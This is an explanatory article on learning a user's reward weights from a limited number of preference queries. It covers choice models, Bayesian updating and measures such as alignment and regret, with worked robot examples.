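# Learning a user's hidden reward weights from a limited number of questions

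## The problem: learning a user's weights from a fixed number of questions

In active reward learning, a machine learns what a particular person wants by asking them questions. For example, a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a desk can move fast or slowly, high or low, and close to the laptop or far from it. All of these motions deliver the coffee, but people disagree about which is best. Few users could write their preference down as a list of numbers, but most can watch two motions and pick the better one. The machine uses a series of these answers to estimate how much each aspect of its behaviour matters to the user, then acts on that estimate.

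Decision theorists call this problem preference elicitation or utility elicitation, roboticists call it active preference-based reward learning, and market researchers study a version of it in conjoint analysis. In all of these fields, the number of questions is limited. The robotics paper *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) notes that the right reward is often highly personal, but that a robot should not ask unlimited questions about it. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) point out that people tire, and that few will use a decision tool that requires an interview of several hours. The system therefore has a query budget, K, which is the number of questions it may ask before it must act. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) set K to 10 for each task when they tested their method on people.

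Ten answers provide very little information. One comparison between two behaviours yields at most one bit, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh point out in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning. Ten comparisons can therefore distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and only if the user never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining possibilities in half.

### Trajectories, features and weights

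A trajectory is one complete behaviour the system could carry out, such as a route through a building or a single sweep of an arm. Formally, it is a sequence of states and actions over a fixed number of time steps. For a language model, a trajectory is a response.

The features of a trajectory, written Φ, are the numbers that describe it. In their coffee task, Merker and colleagues measure at every moment the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person and how upright the cup is. Each feature is the sum of its measurements along the path. More generally, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) allows a feature to be any function of the whole trajectory, such as the closest distance to an obstacle.

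The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features:

R = w·Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w_dΦ_d

The vector w holds the user's weights. A large positive w₁ means the user wants more of feature 1, a negative value means less of it, and zero means indifference. The system already has Φ for every trajectory it might carry out, so it only has to learn w.

The reward is modelled as a weighted sum of features partly for convenience. Bıyık and colleagues describe the linear form as a common assumption that keeps the Bayesian calculation tractable. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, defend it better by pointing out that the features themselves can be as complicated as the designer likes. With speed as the only feature, a linear reward can express only "faster is better" or "slower is better". Adding the square of speed as a second feature lets it express a preference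 for a moderate pace. The designer therefore has to choose suitable features, because the system cannot learn a preference that depends on something outside the list, however many questions it asks.

The usual convention fixes the length of w at 1, so that w₁² + w₂² + … = 1. Doubling every weight doubles the reward of every trajectory and leaves their order unchanged, so only the direction of w, which gives the relative importance of the features, affects which trajectory the system should carry out. With two features, all unit-length candidates lie on a circle, and one angle specifies the user's weights.

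### How a user answers

A query is one question together with the answers it allows. The plainest kind shows two trajectories, A and B, and asks which the user prefers. A query can also offer more options, and the letter for their number is n. (Both Bıyık and colleagues and Dennler and colleagues write K for this number, which is easy to confuse with the budget.)

People do not always pick the option that their own weights favour. They misjudge, or the two options are so close that the choice is nearly arbitrary. The system therefore needs a choice model, an assumed probability of each answer given the user weights. For two options the standard one is

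P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B))))

The reward gap, w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)), is how much more reward A gives this user than B. When the gap is zero, the probability that the user picks A is 0.5. It approaches 1 as the gap grows and 0 as the gap becomes more negative. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply the probability changes with the gap. When β = 0, the user picks either option with equal probability, and when β is very large, the user almost always picks the better one.

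The formula is the two-option case of a more general rule, under which a user picks each of n options with probability proportional to exp(β w·Φ). With two options, dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β w·Φ(A)) gives the expression above. Researchers call it the Bradley–Terry, Luce–Shepard, multinomial logit or Boltzmann-rational model, depending on the field and the number of options. Chajewska and colleagues offer some informal support for its shape, writing that answers in medical interviews are most reliable far from the point where the patient is indifferent and most error-prone right around it. Nearly all of the methods start from this model, although real users depart, sometimes badly, from both the linear reward and this pattern of noise.

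A second reason to fix the length of w is that the choice model depends only on the product of β and w. A user with weights of length 2 and β = 1 gives each answer with the same probability as a user with unit weights in the same direction and β = 2, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart. With the length fixed, β alone describes how reliable the answers are.

Not everyone follows the convention. Dennler and colleagues leave β out and use the length of w in its place. Merker and colleagues allow any length up to 1, but even this mild limit has side effects in their simulations. In some runs, the simulated user attended only to the features that still needed teaching. The weights on those features grew, and because the length of w could not exceed 1, the weights on the other features shrank, even though the answers held no information about them.

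### From answers to a belief

The system keeps a belief, a probability distribution over user weights. At the start the belief may be flat, or it may draw on something the system already knows about this user or about people in general. Each answer then changes it by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w = old belief in w × P(answer | w) ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same product over all candidate weights, and dividing by it makes the new belief add up to 1. The update shifts probability toward the candidates that made the answer more likely. Bıyık explicitly assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and on w. A user who grows tired or changes their mind halfway through would violate this assumption.

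For example, a delivery robot's trajectories have two features, speed and clearance from people, and there are four candidates for w, all equally likely at first. Trajectory A is fast and passes close to people, with Φ(A) = (2, 0). Trajectory B is slow and keeps well clear, with Φ(B) = (0, 2). With β = 1, the user answers A.

| Candidate w (speed, clearance) | Belief before | Reward gap, A over B | P(A given w) | Belief after answer A |
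|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The user who cares only about clearance is now improbable but still possible, since such a user would answer A about one time in eight. The mean of the belief has moved from (0.60, 0.60) to (0.80, 0.40). Its length is about 0.89, less than that of any candidate, because averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result.

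The resulting beliefs depend heavily on β. With β = 5 instead of 1, the same answer would have produced beliefs of 0.50, 0.44, 0.06 and practically zero. A system that overestimates its user's reliability discards candidates because of one answer that may have been a mistake.

The belief is easy to compute for four candidates, but real weights vary continuously, and the exact belief rarely has a simple formula. In practice, systems approximate it with a finite set of sampled weight vectors. Merker and colleagues, for instance, draw a fresh set after every response using the Metropolis–Hastings method, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability.

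### The loop, and the action at the end

Put together, the procedure is short:

1. Choose a query, given the current belief.
2. Show it to the user and record the answer.
3. Update the belief by Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat until the system has asked K queries.
5. Act on the resulting estimate of w.

The algorithm in *INQUIRE*, by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, follows this outline and returns the mean of the sampled weights. Most of the research concerns step 1, the query strategy. Finding the best adaptive sequence of questions is NP-hard in general (Bıyık and colleagues cite a proof), so the usual strategies pick the question that seems best for the next update alone.

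Because reward is linear in w, a trajectory's average reward over the belief equals its reward under the mean weights. A system that maximizes expected reward therefore needs only the mean weights to act in step 5. The rest of the belief matters only for choosing questions.

Suppose the delivery robot has a third trajectory, C, with moderate speed and moderate clearance, Φ(C) = (1.3, 1.3). Before any question, the mean weights give C a reward of 1.56 and A and B 1.20 each, so the robot would carry out C. After the answer in the table, A scores 1.60 and C still scores 1.56, so with K = 1 the robot would carry out A. With K = 2 it can ask another question, say C against A. If the user picks C, the beliefs become roughly 0.30, 0.34, 0.27 and 0.10, the mean moves to (0.73, 0.51), and C leads again by 1.62 to 1.46. For a user whose true weights are (0.8, 0.6), C is the better choice, worth 1.82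 against 1.60. The first answer therefore made the robot's choice worse for this user, even though the answer was honest and the update was correct, and a small budget can run out before another answer corrects such a change.

### Problems that look similar

Inverse reinforcement learning also estimates a reward from human behaviour, often with the same formulas, but it starts from recorded demonstrations that the system did not choose. Bıyık describes the robot as passive during demonstrations, unable to investigate what it is unsure about. If every demonstration runs down an empty corridor, the data don't show how far the robot should stay from people. Demonstrations can also mislead. Bıyık cites work suggesting that people want their autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

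Recorded demonstrations can supply the starting belief, but Merker and colleagues observe that the system then uses its early queries to undo errors about features that the teacher neglected. They built a corrected starting belief that keeps the evidence on well-taught features, discards it on neglected ones and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. In two simulated arm tasks, this raised the reward after five queries by an average of 13.0% compared with the uncorrected start. A demonstration that the system requests, by contrast, is another kind of query and uses up part of the budget.

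Another approach is to pool comparisons from many people and train a single reward model on them. This provides plenty of data, so the limit of K questions is no longer a constraint, but the model doesn't describe any particular user. Suppose half of the delivery robot's users have weights (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). Their answers to A against B split evenly, so the best single fit gives speed and clearance equal weight, and the robot carries out C for everyone. Each user gets a reward of 1.3 instead of the 2 they would get with a personal model. Bıyık notes more generally that a single ordinary reward function cannot encode the preferences of people with different objectives.

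Chajewska and colleagues describe how clinicians in medicine, faced with long interviews, often used one "universal" utility function for every patient, which led to the recommendation of prenatal testing for all women above 35. Their own analysis found that the best course depended considerably on the individual patient's attitude towards miscarriage and towards the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. They used the population data as the starting belief for each new patient, which seems the right use for it, and then updated that belief with her answers.

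A system can also search for one good trajectory without estimating w. Dennler and colleagues describe the best-known method of this type, CMA-ES, which samples a batch of candidate behaviours, asks the user to rank them, and shifts the next batch towards those ranked highest. Users see the options improve as they go, which may not happen when the system maintains a belief over weights. An informative query compares options that tie under the current estimate, and Dennler and colleagues show that near the end of learning such options can have almost no reward for the user, who sees no progress even as the estimate improves. However, direct search tends to offer options too similar for users to rank reliably. It also finds a preferred behaviour without learning why the user prefers it. If somebody moves the furniture, the old route may no longer exist, but a system with an estimate of w can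 still rank the new ones.

### Where the problem comes from

The Bayesian version goes back at least to the prenatal testing work of Chajewska and colleagues. Their patients had to choose one of two diagnostic tests or neither, and then possibly decide whether to terminate the pregnancy. The model had more than 70 outcomes whose value could differ from woman to woman. The questions were standard gambles. In a typical one, the patient considers a health condition and a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death, and says whether she would take the pill. The traditional method was to repeat the question with different values of p until the patient's answer changed, then move on to the next outcome.

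Chajewska and colleagues treated the patient's utilities as random variables instead. After each answer, their algorithm computed the best medical strategy under the current distribution and estimated the patient's expected loss if the interview ended there. It stopped if that loss was below a threshold, and otherwise asked the question expected to improve the decision most. The modern loop is similar, but uses a fixed K in place of the stopping rule. The algorithm's treatment of errors is dated. Each answer ruled out part of the distribution completely, as if patients never erred, although the paper reports that a significant percentage of them give inconsistent answers.

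Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, credited that work but criticized it for looking only one question ahead. Such a strategy assigns no value to asking anything when no single answer could change the decision, even if two or three answers together would. He modeled the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step action when the relevant state is hidden. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each step, the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes a decision, which ends the process. Users can also answer wrongly, at a fixed error rate for each type of question. This formulation is cleaner than fixing the number of questions in advance, because the number follows from the penalty for asking them. It is also much harder to solve, and the paper had to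 use approximation.

Wang and Boutilier took a more cautious approach. They judged a decision by its regret, the reward the user loses compared with the best decision for them. Their procedures looked for the decision with the smallest worst-case regret and tried to reduce that regret with as few questions as possible.

Marketing researchers independently developed a similar approach. In conjoint analysis, they show a respondent several versions of a product and infer from the choices how much price, size or brand matters to that person. Toubia and colleagues (2004) made the interview adaptive, so that a respondent's earlier choices determined which products came next. Each product is described by a short list of attributes. These correspond almost directly to features, and how much each one matters to the respondent corresponds to its weight.

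In robotics, this line of work starts with *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which asked people to compare pairs of generated trajectories for a simulated car. A patient can read about a gamble and a shopper can read a list of attributes, but a driving manoeuvre is continuous motion among other moving cars, so the system has to generate each option under the car's dynamics before anyone can judge it.

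## What makes an estimate good

Researchers need a way to judge the estimate that the system acts on after asking K questions. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) point out in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that the learning problem does not define what makes an estimate good. Most of the measures they found in robotics compare either the estimated weights with the true weights, or the reward the user receives with the best reward available.

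These measures can conflict even in a small case. Suppose the delivery robot's user has true weights (0.8, 0.6), so speed matters to them somewhat more than clearance. The robot asks its one question, comparing A with B, and then starts work in a new building with three routes. The fast route has features (1, 0), the middle route (0.75, 0.6) and the careful route (0, 1). For this user, the routes are worth 0.80, 0.96 and 0.60, so the robot should take the middle route.

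### Comparing weights

The alignment score is the average cosine between the true weights, w*, and weights drawn from the belief:

alignment score = E[ w·w* / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖) ]

Here E is the average over the belief and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A score of 1 means the whole belief points in the right direction, and −1 means it points in the opposite direction. Before any question, the robot's four candidates have cosines of 0.80, 1.00, 0.96 and 0.60 with the true weights, so the average is 0.84. After the answer A, it rises to 0.88.

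Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, also report a measure called alignment, but theirs is the cosine between a single vector, the mean estimate, and the true weights. Fitzgerald and colleagues report the angle between the estimated and true weights, which carries the same information as that cosine. In the example, the answer A improves the other version of alignment but lowers the cosine of the mean from 0.990 to 0.984, which increases the angle from 8.1 to 10.3 degrees.

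When all the candidates have length 1, the alignment score equals the length of the mean multiplied by the cosine of the mean. Answer A concentrates the belief and lengthens the mean from 0.85 to 0.89, which raises the score more than the slightly worse direction lowers it. The score therefore mixes confidence with accuracy, although a robot that acts on the mean gains nothing from the extra length.

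Any cosine also depends on the units of the features. If the designer measures clearance in centimetres instead of metres, the feature becomes 100 times larger and its weight 100 times smaller. The user's weights are then proportional to (0.8, 0.006), and the mean estimate after the answer B changes from roughly (0.40, 0.80) to (0.40, 0.008). Its cosine with the truth rises from 0.89 to more than 0.999, although the robot behaves exactly as before. The number of features, d, also matters because the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of 1/√d. A score of 0.5 is therefore easy to reach by luck with 4 features and very hard with 32.

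Some papers use the mean squared difference between the true and estimated weights instead. For vectors of length 1, this gives the same information as the cosine, because the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine.

### Comparing rewards

Regret is the reward the user loses because the system acts on the estimate. If T* is the best available trajectory under the true weights and T′ is the best under the estimate, then

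regret = w*·Φ(T*) − w*·Φ(T′)

Regret is zero when the system picks the best trajectory for the user, even if its estimated weights are inaccurate. Before any question, the mean weights are (0.60, 0.60) and the system picks the middle route, which is the best one for this user. After the answer A, the mean weights are (0.80, 0.40), and the middle route still scores higher than the fast route, 0.84 to 0.80. Regret is zero in both cases. After the answer B, which this user gives 40% of the time, the mean weights are (0.40, 0.80), and the system picks the careful route because it scores 0.80 and the middle route scores 0.78. The user then gets 0.60 instead of 0.96, a regret of 0.36.

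A regret of 0.36 is hard to interpret without knowing what rewards were possible, so researchers often rescale it. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues use relative reward, which is the reward of the chosen trajectory divided by the best available reward. Fitzgerald and colleagues rescale the chosen trajectory's reward so that the worst possible trajectory for this user scores 0 and the best scores 1. The two measures can differ considerably. With the original trajectories, the answer A led the robot to pick A, worth 1.60 to this user, when the best option, C, was worth 1.82 and the worst, B, was worth 1.20. The relative reward is 0.88, but the score on the scale from worst to best is only 0.65. Relative reward also has to be adjusted when rewards are negative, in which case Wilde and Alonso-Mora invert the ratio.

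| Measure | Before the question | After answer A | After answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Cosine of the mean estimate | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.894 |
| Angle of the mean from the truth | 8.1° | 10.3° | 26.6° |
| Regret, new building | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Reward from worst (0) to best (1), new building | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret, original trajectories A, B and C | 0 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

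Averaged over the two answers this user might give, asking the question slightly improves the alignment score, from 0.84 to 0.85, but increases regret in the new building from 0 to 0.14. This harm is specific to this user. Averaged over all four candidates, the expected reward in the new building rises from 0.81 to 0.82, and a correct update can never lower that average.

### How often the measures disagree

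Wilde and Alonso-Mora built a similar example with a robot that drives at constant speed along curved paths. Its features are the length of the path and its jerkiness. The user's true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with them. On one planning problem, the estimates have regrets of 0.08 and 0.52. When the goal moves, the regrets become 0.17 and 0, so the second estimate is now better.

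They then tested how common this is in three simulated tasks: navigation, driving and serving drinks. They drew random weight vectors and used some as users' true weights and all of them as possible estimates. Across 1,000 pairings of a user with a planning problem, the average correlation between alignment and relative reward was 0.41 to 0.45, depending on the task, and correlations for single pairings ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. However, the estimates were drawn at random rather than learned, so the correlation could be different among the estimates that remain after ten well-chosen questions.

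Dennler and colleagues report both alignment and regret for learning runs with three algorithms in eight simulated settings. In every setting, the algorithms rank in the same order on both measures. Alignment may therefore be enough to decide which algorithm is better on average, even though it poorly predicts how well one robot will serve one user.

Even on average, higher alignment does not always come with higher relative reward. After 20 questions in a ten-feature driving simulation by Wilde and colleagues, one combination of query strategy and answer format reached an alignment of 0.77 and a relative reward of 0.97, while another reached 0.76 and 1.00. The gap in alignment is too small to mean much, but the second combination had already found the best behaviour when its alignment was still about a quarter of the scale below the maximum.

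### Judging an estimate without the true weights

Alignment and regret both require w*, which is known only in simulation. With real users, researchers usually hold out some questions and check how well the learned belief predicts the users' answers. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of held-out choices that the estimate predicts correctly. Wilde and colleagues use the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the belief assigns to the held-out answers.

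Noise in the user's answers makes both accuracy and log-likelihood hard to interpret. Suppose the held-out question is the fast route against the careful one. With β = 1, this user picks the fast route 55% of the time, so even a system that knew the weights perfectly would predict correctly only 55% of the time. Its average log-likelihood would be −0.688 per answer, against −0.693 for a coin toss. Wilde and colleagues warn that wrong predictions are hardly penalized when answers are noisy, and they recommend the log-likelihood mainly for comparing methods. The result also depends on which questions the researcher holds back.

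The user can also judge the outcome directly. In the two user studies by Wilde and colleagues, with 18 and 14 participants, a robot arm served drinks. After each set of ten questions, participants watched the best trajectory under the learned weights and rated how well it fitted their preferences on a five-point scale. This measure needs no model of the user and is the only one here that can reveal a missing feature. However, a participant sees one trajectory and cannot know whether a better one was possible. Someone who gets the fast route, worth 0.80, may be content without learning of the middle route.

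The studies also show that a result can depend on the choice of measure. Participants answered some questions with a slider and others by choosing one option or "about equal". The slider gave better predictions of held-out answers (p < .001), but the ratings of the final trajectories did not differ significantly. With randomly selected questions, the slider's trajectories were even rated slightly lower on average. Either the better predictions made no difference to the behaviour, or a five-point scale and so few participants were not enough to detect a difference.

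### Rank agreement

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced, asks whether the estimate puts pairs of trajectories in the same order as a person does. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, define it as

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the estimate put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the estimate rates as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person rates as equal. The result runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1.

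In the new building, the user ranks the routes middle, fast, careful. The starting estimate puts the middle route first but gives the other two equal reward, so P = 2, X₀ = 1 and the coefficient is 2/√6, or 0.82. After answer A, the estimated order is correct and the coefficient is 1, although the mean weights have moved further from the true weights. After answer B, only one of the three pairs is in the right order and the coefficient is −0.33.

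Rank agreement counts every pair equally, but regret does not. With 20 routes, an estimate that swaps only the best two has a rank agreement of 0.99, yet the user loses the whole difference in reward between them, which may be large. An estimate that finds the best route but reverses the order of the other 19 has a rank agreement of −0.8 and no regret. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient partly because it checks how a reward function ranks all the trajectories, not only those at the top, and partly because finding the best behaviour under each candidate reward was impractical in the environments it studied. Checking the full ranking is useful if the best route may later be closed, but most pairs are irrelevant if the system will always have the same options.

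Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people who set reward weights by hand. They asked 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, to tune the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. The weights were meant to match the preferences of a domain expert, one of the paper's authors, who had picked the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. Participants could study 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the total reward for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

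The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average when participants had seen the coefficient, compared with 20% when they had not (p = 0.042). Participants who saw it also reported a lower workload. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the groups had six and five members, the test was one-sided, and the standard errors of the two success rates were 18 and 20 percentage points. We also learn little from the study about small query budgets, because participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, and the expert made 148 judgements, far more than a budget of ten. With ten held-out pairs and no ties, the coefficient can only change in steps of 0.2.

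### Scoring the whole sequence of questions

All these measures change with every answer, so researchers often plot them against the number of queries and report the area under the curve. Dennler and colleagues connect successive values with straight lines and divide the area beneath them by the number of interactions. Fitzgerald and colleagues report areas over 20 queries.

The area favours early progress, which may not be what a system with a fixed budget needs. Suppose one system's alignment goes 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 over four questions, and another's goes 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.95. The first system has the larger area, 0.70 against 0.54, but with K = 4 the second has the better estimate when it has to act. The area makes more sense if the user might stop at any moment, or has to put up with the robot's behaviour while it learns. For the latter case, Dennler and colleagues also track quality,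 the average true reward of the options in each query. Quality describes what the user sees while teaching the robot and doesn't directly measure the final estimate.

### From weight error to regret

Accurate weights do guarantee good behaviour, within limits. Let ŵ be the estimate scaled to length 1, and let d = Φ(T*) − Φ(T′) be the difference in features between the best trajectory and the one the system picks. The system picks T′ because it scores at least as well as T* under the estimate, so ŵ·d cannot be positive. Subtracting it from the regret can therefore only make the number larger or leave it unchanged:

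regret = w*·d ≤ w*·d − ŵ·d = (w* − ŵ)·d ≤ ‖w* − ŵ‖ × ‖d‖ ≤ ‖w* − ŵ‖ × D

The second inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. Regret is therefore at most the length of the weight error times D, the largest feature distance between any two available trajectories.

In the new building, the distance D between the fast and careful routes is 1.41. After answer B, the weight error is 0.46, so regret can be at most 0.65, and the actual regret is 0.36. After answer A, the weight error is 0.18, so regret can be at most 0.25, and the actual regret is zero. Among the original trajectories, D is 2.83, so the same error after answer A allows a regret of up to 0.51, and the actual regret is 0.22.

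Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that regret has no upper limit for any alignment below 1. With weights of length 1, this is consistent with the bound only if the features of two trajectories can be arbitrarily far apart. Real robots move at limited speeds in finite rooms, so D is finite, but it can be large, and then even a small error in the weights may lead to high regret.

Low regret doesn't guarantee that the estimate is close to the true weights, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour. In the new building, the middle route is best for every weight vector whose angle from the speed axis is between 22.6 and 61.9 degrees. The true weights are at 36.9 degrees, so zero regret shows only that the estimate is somewhere in this 39-degree range. Regret also jumps at the edges of the range. The estimate after answer B is at 63.5 degrees, less than two degrees past the upper edge,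 and the user loses 0.36. To guarantee a regret below 0.05 from the bound alone, the robot would need to know the weights to within about two degrees, which is far more precision than this choice requires.

### Differences that no answer can reveal

Some errors in the weights would remain however many questions the user answered. Apart from the overall scale of w, the simplest case is a feature that never varies among the options. If A and B are equally noisy, the weight on noise drops out of the reward gap, so if all the options are equally noisy, the system learns nothing about that weight from any question. Features that always change together cause the same problem. When a robot drives at constant speed, travel time is proportional to distance, so the system can learn only their combined effect.

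Each two-option query tests one direction in the space of weights, so ten queries test at most ten directions. With 32 features, at least 22 independent directions remain untested, and the estimate along them comes from the starting belief and the fixed length of w.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of all reward functions that fit the feedback equally well the feasible set. Whether the differences between these functions matter depends on what the system will use the reward for. For example, if all the routes it will ever choose between are equally noisy, not knowing how much the user minds noise won't make its choices worse.

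Leaving out a feature the user cares about can lead to worse choices when the available trajectories change. Suppose the user dislikes noise, with a weight of −0.5 on the same scale as the other two weights, and the building opens a service corridor with features (0.9, 0.7) and one more unit of noise than the other routes. A robot that has learned the other two weights exactly, as (0.8, 0.6), but gives noise a weight of zero values the corridor at 1.14 and takes it. The user values it at 0.64, compared with 0.96 for the middle route. More questions about the old routes could not have prevented this loss of 0.32, because those routes are all equally noisy.

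Even with no hidden feature, an estimate that does well on one set of trajectories may do worse on another. The estimate after the answer A works perfectly in the new building but leaves the user 0.22 worse off among the original trajectories. In the simulations by Wilde and Alonso-Mora, the average correlation between relative reward in training problems and in test problems was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks, so good behaviour transfers fairly well in some tasks.

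Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing the action whose largest possible loss over the feasible set is smallest, and reporting that loss. The reported loss measures quality without requiring the true weights. If all four of the robot's original candidates are possible, a user can lose at most 0.40 on the middle route, but up to 1.00 on the fast or careful route. The approach suits feedback that rules candidates out. Under the noisy choice model, every candidate keeps some probability after every answer, so the guarantee would stay at 0.40 however much the robot learned.

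### Weights or behaviour

The argument for judging the weights themselves is strongest when nobody knows where the system will have to act. Lazzati and Metelli treat recovering the reward itself as the goal when the application is still unknown. An accurate w also works with any planner. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that judging a reward function by the behaviour it produces confuses faults in the reward with faults in the planning algorithm. For example, a robot with exactly the right weights may still fail to find the route its user wants.

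Accurate weights also matter if the system explains itself. After answer A, the delivery robot would tell its user that speed matters twice as much to them as clearance, when the true ratio is four to three. The user could not detect this error from the robot's behaviour in the new building, but could correct it after hearing the explanation, before the routes changed. The robot has to state the units it uses, because the ratio depends on them.

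The user experiences only the system's behaviour, so a question that refines the weights without changing that behaviour uses up one of the few questions available. For this reason, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues call precise identification of every parameter wasteful in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. The choice of measure can also change how serious a problem looks. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people who departed from the assumed choice model and found that the damage was large on some measures and modest on others.

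For a system that must act after K questions, regret is the measure that best matches the system's purpose, provided researchers compute it on situations the system did not learn from. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend using several test problems, possibly chosen to be as hard as possible for the estimate. Alignment is a useful addition when those situations are hard to foresee, because the bound limits regret in all of them, as long as the features include everything the user cares about.

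## What the user can be asked to do

Users can reveal their weights by comparing two trajectories, performing the task themselves, pushing a moving arm onto a better path, or approving or disapproving of a single motion. Each produces a different kind of data, so a system that keeps one belief about the user needs a choice model for each.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat all kinds of user feedback as choices from a set of options, and assume that the user is more likely to choose options with more reward. The set is explicit in a comparison, where the user sees both options, but implicit in other kinds of feedback. For example, someone who switches off a robot halfway through a task could have left it running, so the system can treat the switch-off as a choice between a trajectory in which the robot stops and stays where it is and one in which it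 carries on as planned. The system also has to work out which trajectories each option stands for, since only trajectories have rewards, a step Jeon and colleagues call grounding.

Fitzgerald and colleagues, whose INQUIRE algorithm also chooses among modes, express the recipe with two sets. Every answer accepts some trajectories and rejects others, and

P(answer | w) = S(accepted) / (S(accepted) + S(rejected))

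where S adds up exp(β w·Φ(T)) over all the trajectories T in a set. With one trajectory in each set, this is the usual choice model for comparisons.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. The probability distribution that fits this description and assumes nothing else (the one with maximum entropy) has exactly this exponential form. The value of ε determines β, and a smaller ε gives a larger β. The argument doesn't require ε to be the same in every mode, although Fitzgerald and colleagues use β = 20 for all of theirs.

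### One task in four modes

A robot arm carries a bowl of soup from the hob to the table. It can choose among four motions, each described by two features, speed and steadiness. Ana's weights are (1, 0), so she cares only about speed. Ben's are (0.6, 0.8), so he cares somewhat more about steadiness than speed. The robot isn't told which of them it is serving.

| Motion | Speed | Steadiness | Reward for Ana | Reward for Ben |
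|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Brisk | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Gentle | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Crawl | 0 | 4 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The next table applies the formula with β = 1 and the accepted and rejected sets that Fitzgerald and colleagues assign to each mode.

| Mode | The system shows | The user | Accepted | Rejected | Probability for Ana | Probability for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
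| Demonstration | Only the starting position | Performs gentle | Gentle | Rush, brisk, crawl | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Comparison | Rush and gentle | Picks gentle | Gentle | Rush | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Correction | Rush | Changes it to gentle | Gentle | Rush | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Approval | Gentle | Approves | Gentle | Rush, brisk, crawl | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Approval | Gentle | Disapproves | Rush, brisk, crawl | Gentle | 0.91 | 0.64 |

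In a demonstration, the user supplies the whole trajectory. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes physical demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot arm by hand through the entire task. The user needs to know what a good motion looks like and be able to produce it, which is difficult with an arm that has many joints. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) adds that people may not know what they want until they see it.

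The demonstration in the table favours Ben by 4.0 to 1, while the comparison favours him by 6.4 to 1, even though a demonstration rejects every alternative at once. The demonstration is weaker evidence because Ben likes brisk almost as much as gentle, so he often demonstrates brisk instead. The comparison is between gentle and the motion that best separates the two users, and the robot could choose that pair only because it already had Ana and Ben as candidates.

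A demonstration can also cover features that a comparison misses. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses a room with a rug to reach a goal. If both options in a comparison end at the goal, the user's answer may show that the robot should keep off the rug, but it gives no evidence that the user wants the robot to reach the goal. A demonstration gives that evidence, because the user could have led the robot somewhere else. A correction in their example does not, because every possible correction ends at the goal.

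In a comparison, the user only has to watch two motions, remember the first and say which is better. A correction requires more skill, but less than a demonstration, because the user's push changes the arm's position at only one moment and the system computes the rest of the motion. It finds the trajectory closest to the original that passes through the new position and keeps the same start and end, so the original motion bends smoothly towards the user's hand.

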